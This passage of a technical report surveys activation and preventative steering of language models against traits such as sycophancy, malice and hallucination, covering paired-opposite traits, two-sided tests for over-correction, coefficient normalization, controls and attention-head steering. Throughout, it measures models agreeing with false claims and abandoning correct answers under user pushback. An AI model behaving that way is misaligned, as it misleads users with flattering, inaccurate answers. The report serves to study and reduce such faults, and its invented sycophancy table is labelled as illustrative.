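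The same paper found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and the vector's effect on refusals. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that this similarity predicts side effects on safety. Until someone resolves the disagreement, developers shouldn't use cosine similarity to decide which side effects they can skip testing for.

### Paired opposites in fine-tuned models

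Preventative steering changes a model's weights, so studies of how opposite traits appear after fine-tuning are more relevant to it than another inference-time result. *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B to be high or low in each of the Big Five traits, then subtracted the original weights from each copy's weights. Adding this difference to the original model reproduces the trained personality, so subtracting it should produce the opposite personality if high and low are two ends of one axis.

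A judge scored the models' answers to a personality interview from 1 to 5:

| Trait | Original | Trained high | Trained low | High change subtracted | Low change subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.06 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.02 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 1.33 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
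| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Subtracting the "high" change lowered every score, as expected. But subtracting the "low" change, which should have raised the scores, also lowered them for all five traits. The paper's text describes these drops as increases, which contradicts its own numbers. The changes still carry some information about direction, because subtracting the "low" change always left a higher score than subtracting the "high" one.

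A likely reason is that the weight changes have a lot in common. The cosines between the ten changes were above 0.3, even for pairs trained toward opposite traits. Suppose the high change is $g + d$ and the low change is $g - d$, where $g$ is what both kinds of training teach and $d$ is specific to the trait. Subtracting the low change gives

$$-(g - d) = d - g$$

which adds the desired trait but also removes $g$. Sun and colleagues think that $g$ includes ordinary conversational and emotional expression. After subtraction, the models gave disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". The result of removing a personality was therefore often a more impersonal assistant. This resembles the coldness that people fear from over-correction, but it comes from losing something common to all the personalities and not from gaining the opposite of one.

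Preventative steering doesn't subtract weight changes, and it might not remove the shared part in the same way. Still, the result shows that reversing a weight change can fail to produce the opposite behavior even when the model is capable of that behavior, as the separately trained copies were.

A similar failure occurs in a model of proteins. *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025) reversed the neurons associated with low molecular weight and, separately, those associated with high molecular weight. Both interventions made the generated proteins heavier. Reversal did invert the effect for a measure of how water-repellent the protein is. A direction can therefore have a usable opposite for one property but not another, even when both are physical quantities that lie on a scale.

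A model's initial traits also make some ends easier to reach than others. *PERSONA* (2026) scored the high and low ends of each Big Five trait separately under inference-time steering. Carelessness and antagonism, which conflict with safety training, scored 4.80 and 4.75, while dependability scored 4.46. The paper attributes the lower score to the model already being very dependable, which left little room to make it more so.

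*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on different traits and measured how each copy's activations had shifted from the original's on 50 neutral prompts. Some of the traits were opposites in behavior, yet all 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosines. A shared "fine-tuned" direction made up about 52% of the length of each shift. Two shifts that shared only this direction would have a cosine of about $0.52^2 = 0.27$. If the rest of one shift were the mirror image of the rest of the other, the cosine would be $0.27 - 0.73 = -0.46$, so the shared direction alone would not have made the cosine of an opposite pair positive. The paper concludes that traits with opposite behavior do not appear as opposites in the activations.

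Optimism and pessimism would make a good pair for testing preventative steering itself. Grant and colleagues' model ended up less optimistic than it started. It could have begun moving along a single axis toward pessimism, or it could have become more matter-of-fact. They scored only optimism, so a separate pessimism score is needed to show whether the model had begun to predict bad outcomes or had only stopped predicting good ones.

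## Choosing a coefficient and testing for over-correction

The three views predict different behavior, so a developer can check which one holds for a particular model. This requires a two-sided test of both the steered model and the starting model.

### Measuring both kinds of agreement

In this invented example, users present two models with true and false claims, and a developer counts how often each agrees. Model A was trained with steering at a moderate coefficient, and model B at a high one.

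| Model (invented) | Agrees with true claims | Agrees with false claims | Gap | $d'$ | Lean toward agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 95% | 40% | 55 points | 1.90 | +0.70 |
| A | 93% | 10% | 83 points | 2.76 | +0.10 |
| B | 60% | 2% | 58 points | 2.31 | −0.90 |

B scores better than A on a one-sided sycophancy measure, which counts only agreement with false claims, but A has the wider gap between agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones. B's agreement with false claims fell by 38 points, but its agreement with true claims also fell by 35, so its gap is only 3 points wider than the starting model's.

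The last two columns give the signal detection measures from the discussion of refusals. The lean is the average of $z$ for the two rates, and zero means no lean. A is nearly balanced, while B leans toward disagreement more strongly than the starting model leaned toward agreement. B's $d'$ is still higher than the starting model's, because the same underlying shift changes a rate less near 0% or 100%. A developer should therefore report both rates, not just one summary number.

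The choice also depends on how often users are right. If a share $q$ of their claims is true, A responds correctly more often than B when $33q > 8(1-q)$, that is, when $q$ is above about 20%. With equal numbers of true and false claims, B would be better only if endorsing a false claim were more than four times as bad as failing to affirm a true one.

A model that doesn't agree with a claim may be disputing it or taking no position, and the test should count these separately. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) made a similar distinction when testing how models responded to objections to their correct answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B switched to a wrong answer about equally often (41.8% and 43.1%). But Llama dropped its answer without committing to a new one 8.2% of the time, compared with 1.4% for Qwen.

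These counts help tell the three views apart. A model that kept its starting character should match the starting model on every count. A model trained past neutral should dispute more true claims than the starting model, and the number should rise with the coefficient. If a model affirms fewer true claims but doesn't dispute more of them, non-specific suppression is the more likely explanation.

### Matching tests for other traits

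The same design works for other traits:

| Trait | Behavior to count | Cases where it is right | Cases where it is a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Agreeing | True claims | False claims |
| Sycophancy under pushback | Changing an answer | Wrong answer, real evidence | Right answer, no evidence |
| Hallucination | Giving a definite answer | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
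| Malice | Complying | Safe requests, such as XSTest's | Unsafe requests |

Coldness and moralizing need a separate rating of tone, from a judge that sees replies to ordinary requests without knowing which model wrote them.

The replies should also be free text. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose inference-time steering settings using multiple-choice questions, then had a blinded judge score open-ended replies from 0 to 4. Steering against sycophancy lowered the sycophancy score from 2.29 to 1.35, but the hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj steered toward hallucination or against it.

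Both sides also need enough questions. For each model, Aamir and Bin Adil kept only about 30 questions that it had first answered wrongly. Qwen corrected 13.9% of its wrong answers on the half of its questions set aside for testing, with a confidence interval from 2.5% to 28.4%. That interval is too wide to show whether an intervention has made a model stubborn.

Keyword grading can also hide the fault. The reply "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" abandons the correct answer, Mars, but still contains the keyword. Aamir and Bin Adil found that keyword matching underestimated how often the models gave in. Its rates were 18 to 24 percentage points lower than those from a judge model that looked for the final answer.

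### Why coefficients from different studies don't compare

A coefficient multiplies a vector, so its effect depends on the vector's length and the size of the activations. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves each vector at the length the difference of averages produces, while Raj rescales all vectors at a layer to the same length. A coefficient of 2 in one study is therefore not directly comparable to a coefficient of 2 in the other.

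Activation lengths also vary. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and *Angular Steering* (2025) found that activation lengths grow exponentially with depth, at different rates even between models in the same family. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that the same coefficient could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

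A better measure is the size of the added vector relative to the activations:

$$\eta = \frac{|c|\,\lVert v\rVert}{\text{average of } \lVert h\rVert}$$

Suppose one study uses a vector of length 20 where activations average 100, and another uses a vector of length 5 where they average 200. At a coefficient of 2, $\eta$ is 0.4 in the first study and 0.05 in the second, an eightfold difference. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends the same kind of normalization because activations also grow with model size. In Raj's experiments, $\eta$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with how much steering harmed the prediction of ordinary text.

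*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that activation lengths are fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but vary much more in Gemma. The same vector could then push strongly on some prompts and weakly on others, so studies should report the spread of activation lengths as well as the average.

Steering one layer also differs from steering all of them. Grant and colleagues and Tang and colleagues steered one layer, whereas *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* steered every layer. Because the residual stream carries each addition forward, adding the full vector at every layer up to $L$ contributes roughly

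$$c\,(v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_L)$$

This could be a larger dose than a much higher coefficient at one layer. But if a developer adds only the change in the vector from one layer to the next, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$c\,\big[v_1 + (v_2 - v_1) + \dots + (v_L - v_{L-1})\big] = c\,v_L$$

Both calculations ignore how later layers respond to the additions, but they show why a study has to report which vector it added at each layer. It should also report the token positions where it added the vectors, because Grant and colleagues steer at every token, while *Steering Awareness* steers only at the last token of the prompt.

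For preventative steering, it makes sense to measure $\eta$ on the starting model, using the training examples. The coefficient at which those examples are easiest to predict is another useful reference point.

### Choosing the coefficient

The developer should decide on a target before training. If the starting model behaves acceptably, the target is to keep both rates unchanged. If it already has a fault, as in the invented example, the target is the widest gap. A trait score of zero is a poor target because B comes closer to zero than A does.

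Raj's rule for choosing a coefficient is a useful example, though it has been tried only at inference. For seven behaviors in four models, Raj picked the coefficient with the largest effect on the behavior, provided that accuracy on three knowledge and reasoning tests fell by no more than a fixed amount, even at the lower end of each test's confidence interval. Raj then kept these coefficients fixed and repeated the measurements on new questions.

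The effect on behavior was almost the same on both sets of questions, averaging 0.125 on the first and 0.124 on the second, where 1 would be a complete reversal. The limit on damage was less reliable. With a limit of one percentage point, only 9 of 24 steered settings passed on both behavior and accuracy the second time. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 passed, and with five, 43 of 56. Raj cautions that some failures at the one-point limit may reflect sampling error rather than real damage.

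For sycophancy, a developer could minimize agreement with false claims while allowing agreement with true claims to fall by at most three percentage points. A would qualify and B would not, but confirming this takes a large test. If each model were tested on a separate set of 300 true claims, the sampling error in the difference would be about plus or minus 4 points, so A's measured loss of 2 points could reflect a true loss well over three. Narrowing the error to 1 point would take about 4,300 claims per model. Testing both models on the same claims would reduce that to about 750 in the best case, where every answer that changes goes from agreement to disagreement.

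Such a rule limits declines only on the measures it includes. Raj's settings with the three-point allowance lost an average of 10 points on GSM8K, a set of math problems that the rule did not cover. But the test had only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear decline. A developer who is worried about hedging or refusal should set limits for those too.

The sweep also needs small steps. When Grant and colleagues trained on capitalized malicious answers, the share of letters in capitals fell from 80.5% at a coefficient of 1.5 to 21.7% at 2.5. The sweep should also include high coefficients, because those are the most likely to over-correct.

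### Controls and repeated runs

The developer should compare the steered model with both the starting model and an unsteered model fine-tuned on the same data, as in the refusal test described earlier.

Another control is to train with a random vector of the same length. In Grant and colleagues' malice experiment, a random vector gave almost no protection, even though it made the examples nearly as hard to predict as the malice vector did (a loss of 3.94, against 3.97). Making the examples harder to predict was therefore not enough by itself to block the trait.

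Raj used two stricter controls at inference. One was a vector computed from the same examples after randomly swapping which answer in each pair was labeled as showing the trait. The other was a random vector scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. On average, both had close to zero effect on the behavior. Similar controls would help in preventative steering. If agreement with true claims fell just as much after training with a vector from shuffled labels, the drop would probably have little to do with sycophancy.

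Changing the coefficient at inference requires no training, but preventative steering needs a new training run for each coefficient. This is still practical for small models. Grant and colleagues' malice runs took about 15 minutes each on one GPU. Testing eight coefficients with both a trait vector and a random vector, plus an unsteered model, would take 17 runs. Repeating each with three random seeds would take about 13 hours in total.

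### Checking the vector and counting by question

Aamir and Bin Adil published a protocol in September 2026 for checking whether a direction tracks a behavior before steering with it. They asked a model trivia questions and then objected to its answers in one of four ways, such as expressing doubt or claiming expertise. For each question that produced both outcomes, they subtracted the average activations before the model kept its right answer from those before it switched to a wrong one. They averaged these differences to get a candidate direction.

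They scored the direction by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen switch lies farther along it than a randomly chosen kept answer, where guessing gives 0.5. On the data used to build it, the direction scored 0.81 in a pilot with Qwen and 0.71 with Llama. But Qwen's activations have 1,536 dimensions and the pilot had only 52 replies, so almost any labeling of the replies would have looked separable.

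The protocol checks for this overfitting by leaving out every reply to one question, building the direction from the other questions, and testing it on the replies left out. Leaving out single replies would not be enough, because replies to the same question share most of their text. The researchers also repeated the procedure 20 times with shuffled labels, and once on whether the prompt contained an objection, a distinction known to be present. They decided in advance that passing required an AUROC of at least 0.70 that was also two standard deviations above the shuffled results.

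Both directions failed, with best scores of 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama. The known distinction scored 1.000 in both models, so the procedure could detect a strong signal. Aamir and Bin Adil had planned to intervene on the activations only if a direction passed, so they did not run that experiment.

The pass mark is useful for screening but can't replace a behavioral test. Genadi and colleagues' classifier detected sycophancy in Gemma almost perfectly, yet steering along the classifier's direction in the residual stream didn't reduce how often Gemma abandoned right answers. In contrast, the skeptical role vectors in *Playing Devil's Advocate* reduced sycophancy even though they were nearly perpendicular to the sycophancy direction. Aamir and Bin Adil also tested only two small models and read the activations just before the reply, whereas persona vectors are averaged over whole responses.

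Grouping by question matters for trait scores too. If answers to the same question have a correlation of $\rho$, the usual 200 answers (ten to each of 20 questions) carry as much information about the average as

$$\frac{200}{1 + 9\rho}$$

independent ones. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, that is only 36, and the true standard error is about 2.3 times the one that treats all answers as independent. Grant and colleagues' standard errors treat them that way. Aamir and Bin Adil instead resample whole questions to compute their confidence intervals.

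Their small pilot was misleading. In it, Qwen dropped its answer without giving another in 5 of 24 cases when the user said that everyone else disagreed, and in none of 72 cases with other objections. In the larger experiment, it did so in only 9 of 636 cases, spread over three kinds of objection. Some differences between objections did hold up, but they depended on the model. Simple doubt swayed Qwen more than an emotional appeal did, while the reverse was true for Llama. Developers therefore need to test several kinds of objection on the model they plan to use.

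### Steering at attention heads

A more selective intervention could allow stronger steering before good behavior suffers. Three ways to make steering more selective are to remove the overlap between directions, train jointly on pressure and evidence, and steer a few attention heads instead of the whole residual stream.

Izawa and colleagues found three attention heads in a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and three in Llama-3.1-8B, that contributed strongly to all six personas they studied. They compared five places to steer, measuring how well steering at each one controlled the trait while keeping coherence at 80 or above. Steering the three heads worked best in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. In two larger models, such heads were spread over several layers, so they may be harder to isolate as models grow. Because the same heads contribute to all six personas, steering them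 may separate style from knowledge better than it separates sycophancy from warmth.

Genadi and colleagues provide enough data to look at both sides of sycophancy. They report accuracy before and after the user objects, along with $k$, the share of right answers that the model abandoned. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two accuracies, the share of wrong answers that it corrected is

$$\frac{a_2 - a_1(1-k)}{1-a_1}$$

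This gives the last column of the table:

| Model | Steering | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 40.7% | 24% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Attention heads | 34.4% | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 51.7% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Attention heads | 25.0% | 22% |

Gemma improved on both measures. Llama abandoned half as many right answers and corrected slightly fewer wrong ones. That is a much better tradeoff than in Lee's experiment, where nearly 90% of corrections disappeared. But random vectors at Llama's heads also lowered its abandonment to 42.7%, so about a third of the benefit may not depend on the steering direction. Llama's gains were smaller on two other datasets. On MMLU, steering reduced its abandonment from 63.9% to 58.8%, and a system prompt did about as well (58.3%). Gemma's gain persisted on MMLU (52.0% to 44.4%) but nearly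 vanished on ARC-Challenge (52.4% to 51.5%).

Both studies steered only at inference, so it is unknown whether the advantage would survive in preventative steering. Some algebra suggests how to test it. Let $o$ be a head's output and $W$ the matrix that converts it into an addition to the residual stream. Steering the head with a vector $u$ gives

$$(o + c\,u)\,W = o\,W + c\,u\,W$$

In Qwen2.5 and Llama models, this is the same as adding the fixed vector $uW$ to the residual stream after the attention step. Much of the advantage may therefore come from choosing a better vector, which a developer could also add during fine-tuning.

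Steering the head itself during fine-tuning might work differently. Grant and colleagues' training setup adjusts matrices like $W$, so training could change $W$ to counteract the added vector, and that change would remain after training. The model could also learn the trait through other heads and layers. A first experiment could compare $uW$, computed once from the starting model, with an ordinary persona vector at the same $\eta$. It would measure the trained models' agreement with both true and false claims.
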